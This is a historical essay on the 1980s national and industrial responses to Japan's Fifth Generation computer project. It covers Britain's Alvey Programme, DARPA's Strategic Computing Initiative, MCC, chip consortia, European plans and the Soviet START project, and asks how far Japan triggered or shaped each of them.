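Officials at the centre of government had doubts about the whole idea. They asked why the money should go to information technology rather than biotechnology, and whether joint research by companies, which they regarded as a Japanese invention, would suit British habits. The Treasury applied what one source called the "Red Jelly Test", under which an argument for subsidising a technology failed if it was just as strong with the technology's name replaced by "red jelly".

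Geoffrey Howe, the chancellor, thought the proposal "basically a dead duck", but Jenkin persuaded him to leave it in the spending plans that went to Thatcher. She did not comment, which Jenkin took as approval. He expected other ministers to back him when he presented his case at Downing Street, but she attacked it for an hour and nobody helped. "I was taken apart," he told Ringrose. He wrote to apologise and asked Arnold Weinstock, the head of GEC, to assure her that industry would pay its share. She approved the programme two weeks later. In Keliher's version, Thatcher telephoned Weinstock herself to ask whether GEC and others would lend staff. In both versions she wanted proof that the companies were serious.

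Thatcher also insisted that companies pay half the cost of all their projects. The committee had wanted the government to pay 90 per cent where companies would share their results widely, mainly to help small software firms. She and other ministers thought that a company paying only a tenth of the cost would not take the work seriously.

Japan hardly comes up in these recollections, except as the origin of collaborative research. People interviewed years later may have remembered the rows about money best. There is now better evidence of the private discussion. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Minutes of Ministerial Committee on Economic Strategy* (1983) covers a meeting on the Alvey report, and its *Advanced Information Technology* (1983) is the entry for Jenkin's paper to the committee. The government declassified both in August 2013, long after Keliher and Ringrose had finished their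 theses.

The delay is some evidence that ministers did not greatly fear Japan, since a frightened government would probably not have spent eight months arguing about percentages. Lord Avebury, a Liberal peer, criticised the delay on 28 April 1983, when Lord Trefgarne repeated Jenkin's announcement in the House of Lords. Avebury said that if Britain always took this long to react, it would not stand much chance against the Japanese.

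The announcement, as Hansard (1983) records it, cited "the increasing threat of overseas competition" and did not mention Japan. Trefgarne mentioned Japan only in reply to peers who had raised it, saying that the Japanese were making "a major national initiative" and that Britain had to respond. When Avebury asked how much Japan was now spending, Trefgarne had no reliable figures beyond those in Alvey's report, but he was sure that the amount was "fairly substantial".

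### Where the £200 million came from

The programme was budgeted at £350 million over five years. Universities would do £50 million of the research entirely at public expense, and industry would do the other £300 million and pay half. The government's share was therefore £200 million: £110 million from the Department of Industry, £50 million from the research council and £40 million from the defence ministry. The committee's plan would have cost the government about £234 million. Ringrose wrote that Thatcher's rule that industry pay half left the public contribution unchanged, but Trefgarne told the Lords that it had fallen. The £200 million was conditional on industry paying its share and on technical progress.

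Trefgarne also told the Lords that the money "will not add to existing allocations" over the planning period, meaning the next few years, for which the Treasury's public spending survey set departments' budgets. The three departments would have to pay for Alvey out of their existing budgets and spend less on something else. The Abingdon workshop had asked for money on top of existing budgets.

The phrase "existing allocations" does not quite prove that the programme brought no new money. Keliher reports that the Treasury and the Department of Industry had negotiated Alvey's funding in the autumn of 1982, so by April 1983 those allocations could have included an increase that the department had won with Alvey in mind. Ringrose, however, wrote that the programme got no new money and that the department paid for it at the expense of its other industrial schemes. The defence ministry's share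 was trivial next to its annual budget of about £18 billion, and the ministry would probably have spent more than £40 million if it had gone ahead with its own chip programme.

On 16 December 1982 the education secretary announced extra provision for training and research in information technology, starting in 1983–84. It included 70 new university posts (Hansard, 1983) and 1,000 additional postgraduate studentships. In March 1983 a junior minister said that substantial parts of this would go to areas central to Alvey's report (Hansard, 1983). Keliher, citing the *Financial Times* of 17 December, puts the extra money for information technology at £100 million. This money is more likely than the Alvey Programme itself to have added to British spending, though some of it may have reached the programme through the research council.

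The £350 million figure greatly overstates the size of Britain's reaction to Japan. Nearly half of it was private money, some of which companies would have spent anyway, and the rest came largely or entirely from existing budgets. Moving money can still matter. Here it meant that three departments paid for one plan, and that companies had to work with each other and with universities to get the grants.

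### How Japanese was it?

In July 1982 John Butcher, a junior industry minister, told the Commons that "fifth generation" was a Japanese term for subjects that Britain already supported "in a rather fragmentary way" (Hansard, 1982). The Alvey Programme covered four of these subjects. The change in the budget between the workshop and the committee shows how far the programme followed Japan.

| Field | Abingdon workshop, January 1982 (£ million) | Alvey committee, September 1982 (£ million) |
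|---|---|---|
| Chips | 65 | 90 |
| Computer-aided chip design | 45 | 25 |
| Knowledge-based systems | 30 | 26 |
| Demonstration projects | 30 | 58 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 |
| Human-machine interfaces | 5 | 44 |
| Communications and distributed computing | 18 | 19 |
| Education | – | 20 |
| Management and other costs | 27 | – |
| Total | 250 | 352 |

The workshop came closest to the Japanese plan. Like the Japanese, its members hoped knowledge-based systems would let their country escape the market IBM dominated, though one member insisted that their proposal was no "crib of the Japanese programme". They meant the other technologies to serve that goal, but they gave £110 million to chips and chip design and £60 million to research and demonstration projects in knowledge-based systems.

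The committee added £100 million to the total but took £4 million away from research on knowledge-based systems, which fell to about 7 per cent of the budget. Most researchers in this field were academics, and the committee had only one academic member. The chipmakers GEC, Plessey and Inmos all had seats. Some of the most powerful people involved opposed the emphasis on artificial intelligence altogether. The plan became less like Japan's as companies took over most of the writing from the Tokyo delegates.

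Derek Roberts of GEC, who was also working on the chip plans for ESPRIT, adapted the chip section from the European draft by removing the parts that concerned Siemens and the French company Thomson. The person who prepared the section told Keliher that there was no point in starting again: "We've already bloody well done this in the context of Europe." Philip Hughes of Logica, in turn, took the Alvey software drafts to Brussels while the committee was still working on them.

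Officials played down this overlap because they feared ministers would see ESPRIT as a reason to cancel Alvey. Baker told the Commons in May 1983 that the committee had developed its proposals "in full knowledge" of the ESPRIT discussions (Hansard, 1983). Oakley, who sat on the committee, later told Ringrose that it had essentially planned Alvey "as if Esprit did not exist". Thatcher first heard of ESPRIT from a European official at a dinner, when her government had nearly decided on Alvey. The next morning she wanted to know why Britain was doing the same thing twice.

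Collaboration between companies was the programme's most Japanese feature. Scores of British firms agreed to share research, which nobody had tried on this scale in Britain. As with ESPRIT, though, the model was older than the Fifth Generation. Keliher names Roberts among the British experts who had worried about Japan's VLSI project in the 1970s. The committee quickly rejected a central laboratory like ICOT, partly because companies would refuse to use technology that others had invented. It chose a small directorate to hand out grants, an arrangement the research council had already used in the 1970s.

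### Would Britain have done it anyway?

The best evidence that the Tokyo announcement triggered the programme is that no costed plan existed before it. Clarke had tried several ways to get his money back from the research council without success, and the department could not pay for his workshop. The delegation's briefing brought the companies together, and there they asked for the inquiry that produced the programme. Alvey's committee called the Japanese project the "catalyst" for its formation.

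However, ministers and officials in London were moving towards something similar. Thatcher's office was planning a reception for the computer industry by 11 September 1981, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Science and Technology* (2012), a list of papers from her private office. By 27 October, five days after the Tokyo conference ended, the Cabinet Office was calling it a "reception/seminar". Baker organised a seminar where Thatcher heard the delegation's findings. If this was the same event, it was already being planned before the news from Tokyo arrived.

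If MITI had never held its conference, the defence ministry might well have started its chip programme anyway, at full cost. The research council would probably have given some support to knowledge-based systems, since Michie and Kowalski were already asking for it, and Clarke and Thomas would have kept pushing for a national programme. Most importantly, ESPRIT would still have appeared in May 1982 with a chip plan that British companies had helped to write. Officials who resented money going through Brussels would have had a strong reason to propose a British version.

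On this evidence, Japan's announcement probably brought the Alvey Programme forward by a year or so and combined what might have been three smaller programmes into one. It had less effect on the content, and perhaps very little on total public spending. Japan served as a justification for much of the money, but the departments that paid had their own reasons to want the research, which either predated the conference or had nothing to do with it.

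The timing may have mattered more than the word "acceleration" suggests. After the general election of June 1983, the Department of Industry merged with the Department of Trade, and a new secretary of state replaced Jenkin, who had fought for the programme in Cabinet. If the inquiry had started even six months later, its report would have reached ministers shortly before the election or after it, and Thatcher, who had needed much persuading, might have turned it down.

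## The United States: the Strategic Computing Initiative, 1979 to 1983

The Strategic Computing Initiative was an American military programme to build computers that could see, understand speech and reason. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's most speculative research, ran it from 1983 to 1993 and spent about $1 billion. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account of how it began. DARPA commissioned the book but stopped paying for it before it was finished.

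British ministers hardly mentioned Japan when they announced Alvey. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, by contrast, readily cited Japan to members of Congress, although he had come to think the Fifth Generation project was no great threat. Japan looks more like DARPA's justification for the programme than its motive. But Congress controlled the money, and if its members approved the funding because they feared Japan, Japan's announcement could still have triggered it.

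### Kahn's terms

Robert Kahn had helped design the ARPANET, the military-funded network from which the Internet grew. In August 1979 he became director of DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, long the main source of money for American computer research. He took the job on condition that the office's budget would grow, and Robert Fossum, who then ran DARPA, readily agreed. By 1982 the budget had risen from its 1979 low to $82 million.

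Kahn wanted to reverse DARPA's shift away from basic computing research in the 1970s. During the Vietnam War, Congress had pressed the Pentagon to pay only for research with a military use. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, held the computing budget flat and cut artificial intelligence projects that he thought had no clear goal. Basic research's share of the office's money fell from about 60 per cent at the start of the decade to 42 per cent in the 1980 budget. Kahn thought the universities had more good researchers than they had money to employ.

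He also believed that three technologies were about to advance quickly. Engineers were learning to put 10,000 to 100,000 transistors on a chip. Conventional computers, which pass all their data through one processor, were approaching a speed limit, and parallel machines, which use many processors, offered a way around it. Artificial intelligence had disappointed people partly because computers were too weak, so better chips and parallel machines might improve it.

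These were close to the Japanese committee's choices, without the commitment to logic programming, and DARPA had already funded all of them. It had supported artificial intelligence since the 1960s and had helped pay for the ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer that the University of Illinois completed in 1972. In 1979 Kahn approved a service that made chips for university researchers from designs they sent over the network. The service later became part of Strategic Computing.

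Before the Tokyo conference, Kahn was therefore in a stronger position than his British counterparts, who were fighting a forecast cut. His budget was already growing in the right fields. However, he had not proposed a separate programme, and a few years of budget growth for one office would not necessarily have led to one.

### Autumn 1981

Cooper, an electrical engineer who had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, became DARPA's director in July 1981. His friend Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, had recruited him. DeLauer told him that President Reagan planned to double the defence budget in five years. Jimmy Carter had already increased defence spending after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and before leaving office he recommended another $26.4 billion for 1982. Reagan asked for $32.6 billion on top of that.

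Roland and Shiman exaggerate when they write that Reagan "practically doubled" defence spending in his first year. In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of their book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Alic pointed out that spending rose by 18 per cent from 1981 to 1982, or 9 per cent after inflation. That is still a large increase for one year, and the Pentagon expected further increases whatever Japan did.

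When Cooper asked his staff for new ideas, Kahn suggested a major effort to develop his three technologies and move them from universities into industry. The suggestion reached Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was presenting its plan in Tokyo. Roland and Shiman call the timing a coincidence.

Roland and Shiman are probably right, since Kahn had wanted more money for two years and a new director had just invited proposals. But "the fall of 1981" is too vague to show that Kahn spoke before he heard the news from Tokyo. He did not put the idea on paper until September 1982, and by then he was certainly thinking about Japan. Roland and Shiman themselves list the Japanese announcement as one of his reasons for wanting a larger budget.

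Cooper and Kahn spent part of the following year trying out the idea on universities and companies. The researchers liked it. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, was already so worried about Japan that he was writing to the presidents of computer companies. Others were less worried about Japan but trusted Kahn and could see there would be money for everyone.

Cooper remembered the companies as indifferent. This is odd if the whole country was panicking about the Fifth Generation, because these companies had the most to lose. Roland and Shiman doubt his memory, since American firms were then setting up joint research ventures such as MCC. They suspect the companies were wary of working with the government and of research that would take many years to produce results.

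### Three versions of the plan

Kahn and Cooper disagreed about how to ask for the money. Kahn wanted to fund good people in promising fields and see what they found. He liked to compare this with the expedition of Lewis and Clark, who could not have described the American West before they crossed it. Cooper thought Congress would want to know what it was buying. Over the next year the plan went through three main versions, and the reasons for the programme changed far more than the research.

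| | September 1982 | May 1983 | October 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six years | Ten years, in two phases | Ten years |
| Cost | $648 to $730 million | $689 million for the first phase | About $600 million for the first phase |
| Main argument | Competition with Japan | The Soviet Union | Military applications |
| Core research | Chips, supercomputers, artificial intelligence | Chips, computer design, artificial intelligence | Chips, computer design, artificial intelligence |
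| Promised uses | One or two, mostly after the programme | Pilot's assistant, battle management, unmanned submarine | Pilot's associate, battle management, driverless land vehicle |

Kahn wrote the September 1982 version as an appendix to a budget review. He first remarked that recent fighting in the Middle East and the Falklands had shown how much computers mattered in battle, but he did not develop the point, and his main argument was about Japan. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose artificial intelligence. They had overtaken American firms in memory chips within a decade, and he called artificial intelligence "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

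Kahn's comparison greatly overstated what Japan would do. DARPA later asked for $50 million for the first year of Strategic Computing, more than the Fifth Generation project spent in its first three years.

Cooper liked the proposal but wanted it to say more about what the armed forces would get. He consulted some members of Congress and their aides, who were friendly but told him he would need a clear, forceful case to win $600 or $700 million. He also paid for a study by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon. In January 1983 DeLauer asked the board for a list of high-priority military uses for the new machines. The Pentagon was looking for uses for a programme that Kahn had already priced, so it seems unlikely that a military need had produced it.

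The Defense Science Board's task force, under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, did not report until December 1984, a year after Congress had provided the money. *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) listed seven promising uses and approved of the three that DARPA had chosen by then. The task force also warned that nobody knew exactly how to give a vehicle the vision it would need, or how to make a computer follow a pilot's ordinary speech. It thought a combat system would need about 10,000 rules and have one second to produce an answer, whereas a laboratory demonstration might apply 100 rules and take a day.

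Two members had stronger doubts. Robert Everett, who had helped build the American air defence computer network, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their own problems more than faster machines. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, feared bright young scientists would waste years on problems that were not yet ready to be solved. By then the two men could do little to change the programme.

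Kahn finished the next version, "Strategic Computing and Survivability", in May 1983. In it, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the foreign threat, although Kahn still described the programme as "a fifth generation activity". He now promised specific military systems, but they accounted for only $130.5 million of the $689 million he wanted for the first phase. Most of the rest was for the research he had wanted all along.

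Some of the military arguments for that research may also have been convenient. Kahn proposed making chips from gallium arsenide instead of silicon, arguing that military electronics had to survive a nuclear explosion. Alic's review in *Issues in Science and Technology* gives a bureaucratic explanation, which he says most observers accepted. The Pentagon had given VHSIC, a separate military chip programme, a near-monopoly on research into silicon circuits, so DARPA had to work on something else.

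The emphasis on the Soviet Union led critics to suspect that Strategic Computing was a front for missile defence. Reagan had announced his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, on 23 March 1983, three weeks before DARPA first presented Strategic Computing to Congress, and Cooper claimed to have named both programmes. Roland and Shiman found no evidence that the computing programme was a front, and Cooper himself did not expect missile defence to work in his lifetime.

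Cooper was still not satisfied with Kahn's plan. In August 1983 Lynn Conway, a computer scientist known for simplifying chip design, joined DARPA to run the programme under Kahn. When Kahn went into hospital for surgery, Cooper had Conway rewrite the plan. She took a small team to a contractor's offices in Virginia, away from the distractions of DARPA. Kahn thought the result "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timetables Cooper wanted, but only if neither his name nor Conway's appeared on the plan.

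The final version of the plan, dated 28 October 1983, reversed the order of Kahn's argument. He had imagined the programme as a pyramid, in which better chips made better computers possible, better computers made artificial intelligence possible, and useful machines would follow. Conway's team started with the useful machines and worked down to the chips they would require. A driverless reconnaissance vehicle, for example, was to cover 50 kilometres of open country at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. The team estimated that the vehicle would need an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules, that could apply 7,000 rules a second, compared with 50 to 100 for existing systems.

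The vehicle had replaced the unmanned submarine in Kahn's May draft. This had a political advantage because each service now had its own project: the vehicle for the Army, the pilot's associate for the Air Force and battle management for the Navy.

The programme itself had changed very little. All three versions would have paid for chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence, the fields that Kahn had favoured since he took over the office. The cost of the programme or its first phase stayed between about $600 million and $730 million. Kahn's wish to rebuild academic research also survived, in a proposal for about ten new computing research communities of around 100 professionals each. Since the research stayed much the same when the rival changed from Japan to the Soviet Union, neither rival is likely to have determined it.

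Part of the May draft does resemble Japan's programme. Kahn promised that machines for logic programming would go from 10,000 inferences a second to 100 million, the lower end of Japan's target, by 1990. He also wanted to simulate "data flow" computers, an American design that the Japanese had taken up before anyone had properly tried it in the United States.

But these were two of eleven lines of research on computer design. Kahn also planned faster machines for Lisp, an American language for artificial intelligence that DARPA had supported since the 1970s. Conway's team reduced the list to four broad kinds of computer and dropped the separate heading for logic machines. Japan's most distinctive technical choice therefore had only a small place in the American programme.

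### The sale to Congress

When arguing for the programme, Cooper and Kahn talked to researchers mostly about money for laboratories and to military officers about weapons. Peter Denning, a former president of the Association for Computing Machinery, thought DARPA's real aim was to rebuild academic computer science. In his view, it sold the research by "playing on feelings about Japan and Germany catching up with us" and won the Pentagon's support with visions of computerised defences.

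According to Roland and Shiman, the argument about Japan worked best in Congress, though Cooper and Kahn believed it least. Roland and Shiman trace much of the alarm in Congress to *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had visited Japan, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. The book warned that the Japanese were about to take over artificial intelligence, another technology invented in America. In June 1983 Feigenbaum told the House science committee that the era of reasoning machines was "inevitable". He recommended DARPA, which he compared to MITI, as one of the bodies that could respond to the challenge.

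Feigenbaum had a stake in the outcome because DARPA had long funded his research. Many computer scientists thought he was exaggerating and called him "chicken little". Their criticism did him little harm in Congress, presumably because members were more interested in warnings that America was about to lose its lead than in reassurances that it was safe.

The book cannot explain all of the alarm. In April 1983, two months before Feigenbaum testified, Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". DARPA had asked for $50 million to start Strategic Computing in the 1984 budget year, and Battista urged it to spend "a substantially higher" amount. He cited cars and Silicon Valley's chipmakers as examples, and expected computers to be next. He may well have heard about Feigenbaum's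 book, but anyone who had watched those two industries could have reached the same conclusion without it.

Cooper and Kahn had gone to Japan to see the threat for themselves. They came back thinking the Japanese were far behind in computers and artificial intelligence and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper believed Japan mainly wanted machines that could translate, because its language put it at a disadvantage with Western countries.

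He used the argument anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he told Roland and Shiman in 1994, and he said he had done so "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. He even claimed he made the trip to Japan specifically to gather material. Japan had therefore dropped out of Kahn's written case by May 1983 but remained in the sales pitch, and a historian who had only the May draft would badly underestimate Japan's importance.

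### The money

Congress approved the programme in the defence appropriations act for 1984, which Reagan signed on 8 December 1983. Roland and Shiman imply an earlier date in an endnote, writing that DARPA activated a support contract on 11 October, after Congress had approved the programme. They may mean the separate law that authorises defence programmes, which normally comes first and does not provide the money. Six months before Conway's team finished the plan, Battista had already asked DARPA to spend more, so the plan's detailed military promises cannot have won him over.

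Unlike Alvey, Strategic Computing brought new money. DARPA added it to its existing computing budget, so researchers in other fields had no reason to object. The programme eventually cost more than Kahn's office had spent in its first twenty years, before adjusting for inflation.

The total of $1 billion comes from accounts that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. They add up to $1,000,417,775.68, but this figure is imprecise because the accounts do not separate money DARPA had spent from money it had only committed, and because funds for secret programmes moved in and out of the same budget. A former DARPA official guessed that the secret transfers roughly cancelled out. All but about $600,000 of the total dates from the 1984 budget year or later.

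It is harder to know how much the programme added to what DARPA would have spent on computing anyway. Alic's review in *Issues in Science and Technology* criticises the book for giving no figures for similar research, at DARPA or elsewhere, before and after the new money arrived. The best available comparison is with the $82 million that Kahn's office had in 1982. Strategic Computing averaged about $100 million a year, some of it through other offices. This was probably well above what Kahn could have got from ordinary budget growth, but nobody has worked out how large that growth would have been.

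### Congress and the case for a trigger

Paul Losleben, a DARPA programme manager, told Roland and Shiman in 1994 that Strategic Computing "would never have happened" without the Fifth Generation project. He said this contradicted the "party line".

There is a good argument for his view. DARPA's whole budget was $576 million when Cooper arrived, and the final plan called for Strategic Computing to reach $150 million a year. The agency could not have found that much without closing other programmes, so it needed more money from Congress. Reagan's first defence increase had passed easily, but later ones met more resistance, and Cooper had to persuade people who were growing sceptical of military spending. Fear of Japanese industry could persuade members who did not want to buy another weapon. The most direct evidence is that Battista offered DARPA more than it had asked for and gave Japan as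 the reason.

DARPA's budget was already growing. In the spring of 1982, before Kahn had written his first draft, Cooper asked Congress for $757 million for the agency, about $180 million more than its budget when he arrived. The Pentagon's total request that year was $258 billion. The $50 million for the first year of a computing programme was small by comparison, and DARPA had a good reputation in Congress for choosing technologies well. Cooper might have got the money without mentioning Japan, by pointing to the pilot's associate and the Soviet Union.

 

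As in Europe, Japanese sales were already causing alarm. Battista worried about cars and chips, and the VHSIC programme had begun in 1979 partly because of concern about Japanese chips. The Tokyo conference added a reason to fear Japanese competition in artificial intelligence in particular. Without it, the same alarm might have led to more funding for chips and none for reasoning machines.

The evidence about Congress is also weaker than Losleben's confidence suggests. Roland and Shiman rely mainly on Battista, a staff member, and Feigenbaum, a witness, neither of whom had a vote. Cooper and Losleben were speaking eleven years after the events, and Cooper was describing his own skill as a salesman, which he may have exaggerated. DARPA never gave the historians full access to its records, and they came to think that the programme's veterans had not lied to them but had not told them everything.

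Denials from the time are no more reliable. The Defense Science Board task force wrote in 1984 that the military programmes were "not knee-jerk responses to Japanese programs". But Cooper had sponsored its study, a DARPA manager was its executive secretary, and Japanese competition was outside its remit. Kahn recalled in 1995 that DeLauer had been especially worried about the Fifth Generation. If so, at least one senior Pentagon official took seriously the threat that Cooper was using as a sales pitch.

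Roland and Shiman attribute the programme to four things that came together: Kahn's belief that the technologies were ready, Reagan's defence money, the Japanese announcement, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They think it futile to guess what would have happened without any one of these. But Kahn's ambitions and the rise in defence spending predated the Tokyo conference, and Cooper had arrived three months before it. DARPA would very probably have spent more on chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence in the mid-1980s even without MITI's programme.

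It is less certain that the extra spending would have become a separate programme of this size without the Japanese announcement. Kahn first estimated the cost eleven months after the conference, in a document that used Japanese spending as its benchmark, and Cooper then relied on Japan to get the money through Congress. The announcement is therefore better described as accelerating the American programme than as triggering it, and it mostly affected the amount of money. In Britain, by contrast, the announcement probably did more to bring the programme forward than to increase public spending.

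## Company consortia, smaller states and the Soviet Union, 1982 to 1988

Alvey, ESPRIT and Strategic Computing are a poor sample for judging the effect of the Tokyo announcement. They are well known because governments funded them, and anyone who looks only at programmes that exist will conclude that every government responded. A fairer sample would also include companies that funded their own research, chip programmes with other causes, countries that already had plans, and the Soviet Union, where officials considered a large response but ended up with a small one.

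In this wider group, two small laboratories did the research that most resembled Japan's, but the largest sums went to programmes that had little to do with reasoning machines.

### MCC

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC, was a research company that American computer and chip makers owned jointly. The idea came from William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data. In early 1982, a few months after the Tokyo conference, he gathered industry executives in Orlando, Florida, and proposed that their companies pool some of their long-term research. They founded MCC later that year. Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency, signed on as its head in January 1983, and the company settled in Austin, Texas.

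Ten companies founded MCC, including Motorola, Digital Equipment and Advanced Micro Devices. Each paid a one-time fee of $500,000 for its shares, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*. By January 1984 MCC had thirteen members. IBM never joined, though most of the other large American firms did, according to Tech Monitor's *America’s flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots*. The founding fees totalled $5 million, but members also paid for the research itself, and MCC's annual budget was soon between $50 million and $75 million.

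None of this was government money, and MCC accepted none for many years. It did need Washington's permission. The Los Angeles Times' *Inman to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort* reported that the first companies had to overcome antitrust objections, since rivals who do research together might also fix prices together. In 1984 Congress passed a law that reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. If MCC was a response to Japan, the government contributed by changing the law.

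Accounts of MCC disagree about which Japanese threat led companies to found it. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) says the companies chartered it "largely in response" to the Fifth Generation project. Texas Monthly attributes its founding to the damage that Japanese electronics firms had already done to their competitors, and the IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, a summary of a book on MCC, gives much the same reason.

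Norris had a broader complaint about Japan's policy of picking industries for rapid growth, which Clifford (1984) said angered him. Japan's VLSI chip project of 1976 would have justified this complaint just as well as the Fifth Generation did. Clifford quoted Norris as saying that it was "time to play hardball with Japan", and Norris had proposed banning Japanese graduate students from American universities. He was also used to sharing costs with rivals, because Control Data had run a joint disk-drive company with Honeywell since 1975.

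MCC had four main research programmes, in chip packaging, software engineering, computer-aided design and advanced computer architecture. Only the last, which covered artificial intelligence, databases, human-machine interfaces and parallel processing, looks much like the Japanese plan, but MCC did not adopt Japan's commitment to logic programming. It was reportedly the largest single customer of both leading makers of Lisp machines.

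The timing is the best evidence for the Fifth Generation's influence. Clifford, writing in January 1984, dated Norris's leadership of the industry's "counterattack" to the previous two years, so it began soon after the Tokyo announcement. *A review of progress at MCC* (Fischetti, 1986) records that MCC also announced it would enable its founders to introduce "fifth-generation" technology. Norris would probably have wanted some joint venture anyway, but persuading nine other companies to join one within a year was much harder, and the news from Tokyo very likely helped.

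The companies stayed interested in MCC after they stopped treating it as a race with Japan. Fischetti found that by March 1986 "beating Japan" was no longer among MCC's objectives. Only three months earlier, Electronics (1985) had reported that MCC was ahead of schedule and that satisfied members were giving it more money. If the project had been purely defensive, it should have lost support as its members stopped talking about Japan.

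### Three chip programmes

American chip programmes show that Japanese competition could prompt government funding without the Fifth Generation. The Pentagon's VHSIC (very-high-speed integrated circuits) programme already had its first research contracts in 1980, the year before the Tokyo conference. It eventually cost about $1 billion, roughly as much as Strategic Computing.

The Semiconductor Research Corporation dates from 1982, so it is easier to mistake for a response to the conference. The chipmakers' trade association sponsored it to pay for university research, and its chairman was Erich Bloch, a vice-president of IBM. According to StorageNewsletter, IBM also led an effort that year to organise a consortium of disk-drive companies. With MCC, that makes three American consortia in about a year. But disk drives have nothing to do with machines that reason, and university research on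 semiconductors is only distantly related to them. More plausibly, all three consortia arose because Japanese firms were gaining in several product markets at once while research was becoming too expensive for one company.

Fourteen chipmakers founded SEMATECH in Austin in 1987, after most American firms had given up making the main type of memory chip. They wanted to improve manufacturing and the equipment it depended on. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the companies matched it. By then American politicians had accepted that the government might pay for companies to work together, and MCC had helped to make the practice familiar. But the government still funded SEMATECH because American firms had lost sales to the Japanese memory-chip industry. StorageNewsletter reports that government funding stopped after the American industry regained its lead in the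 1990s, as you would expect if the funding depended on competition from a rival.

VHSIC and SEMATECH also make it harder to credit the Fifth Generation with the programmes that came between them, because the American government spent heavily on computing technology in response to Japan both before the announcement and long after the excitement about it had passed.

### France and West Germany

France's large electronics plan of 1983, *La Filière Electronique*, came less than two years after Tokyo's programme, but French research spending was already rising. *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development* traces the increase to 1980, when President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing planned to increase government research funding by 8 per cent a year, after inflation, for five years. Every candidate in the 1981 presidential election promised more money for research. François Mitterrand, who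 won that May, more than doubled Giscard's target, and a law later set a goal of raising research spending from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent of national output by 1985.

Mitterrand's government also nationalised much of the electronics industry, so it had companies to rebuild as well as laboratories to fund. The plan contained fourteen national projects, including a large French computer, components for small ones, and consumer electronics. It was supposed to create 80,000 jobs and a trade surplus. These aims reflected the government's worry about imports. American suppliers had about 22 per cent of the French market for information technology, and Japanese suppliers had 7 per cent.

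The French plan's headline figure was 140 billion francs over five years, or about $18.7 billion. This was far more than any other programme of the period, but most of it was probably existing research spending. In 1982, French industry already spent $2.2 billion a year on research in the field and public laboratories spent another $0.6 billion, which would have come to $14 billion over five years. The comparison is rough because the franc was falling. The plan still proved too expensive for the government.

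West Germany had an even longer record. Its federal government funded a series of data-processing programmes between 1967 and 1979, and in March 1984 it adopted a broader plan for information technology, worth about DM 3 billion over five years. Given the gap after 1979, Japan could have hastened the new plan. But the government adopted it nearly two and a half years after the Tokyo conference, and its officials had already run several such programmes, so they did not need MITI to give them the idea.

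### Munich and Stockholm

The European Computer-Industry Research Centre (ECRC) opened in Munich in 1984. Bull of France, ICL of Britain and Siemens of Germany owned it in equal shares and paid for all of it. They were also among the twelve companies behind ESPRIT, but they kept the centre separate from the European funding programmes. "The good thing about it is that it's ours!" Jacques Stern, a former head of Bull, once said, according to Tech Monitor.

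Diomidis Spinellis, who spent six months at ECRC in the late 1980s, described a staff of 120 from sixteen countries. *The Software Management Process at ECRC* (Spinellis, 1990) describes research based on two ideas, knowledge bases and logic programming. One of the four research groups worked on computer designs for running logic programs. The centre later produced the Knowledge Crunching Machine, an add-on processor for workstations that ran Prolog programs 10 to 20 times faster.

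ECRC's content shows more Japanese influence than that of any of the large programmes, because special hardware for logic programming was the oddest choice in the Japanese plan. Prolog came from Europe, so three European companies could have arrived at logic programming by themselves. But they would have been less likely to base a laboratory on it if eight Japanese manufacturers had not just backed the same idea. ICL and Siemens had a further reason to keep up, since both sold machines made by Fujitsu, one of the eight.

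Commercially, however, the owners seem to have been more worried about IBM than Japan. In February 1985 the three joined Nixdorf, Olivetti and Philips in an agreement to standardise much of their minicomputer software. Anders and Hudson (1985), in *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM*, reported that the purpose was to win customers from IBM. Spinellis likewise attributed ECRC to the industry's wish to consolidate Europe's position in the computer market. The owners may well have taken a research idea from Japan to compete with IBM.

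In Sweden, the telephone-equipment maker Ericsson and the state telephone agency, Televerket, took the initiative in founding the Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS) near Stockholm in 1985. The institute was a response to ICOT. One of its first projects was to run Prolog on several processors at once, and in its first year it also began writing its own version of the language. Sweden did not belong to the European Community and had no automatic place in ESPRIT, so its companies had more reason than most to start research at home.

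SICS and ECRC could follow Japan closely because they were small. A few dozen researchers can commit to one approach, whereas the large programmes had to satisfy chipmakers, armed services or a dozen companies, each with its own research to protect.

### The Soviet START project

START was a three-year Soviet project to build and test parts of a fifth-generation computer. Its participants acknowledged Japan's influence more openly than almost anyone in the West. *Project START*, an article in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, presented MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey as answers to "Japan's challenge". Krayneva (2023), in a history of the team, also describes START as a response to Japan.

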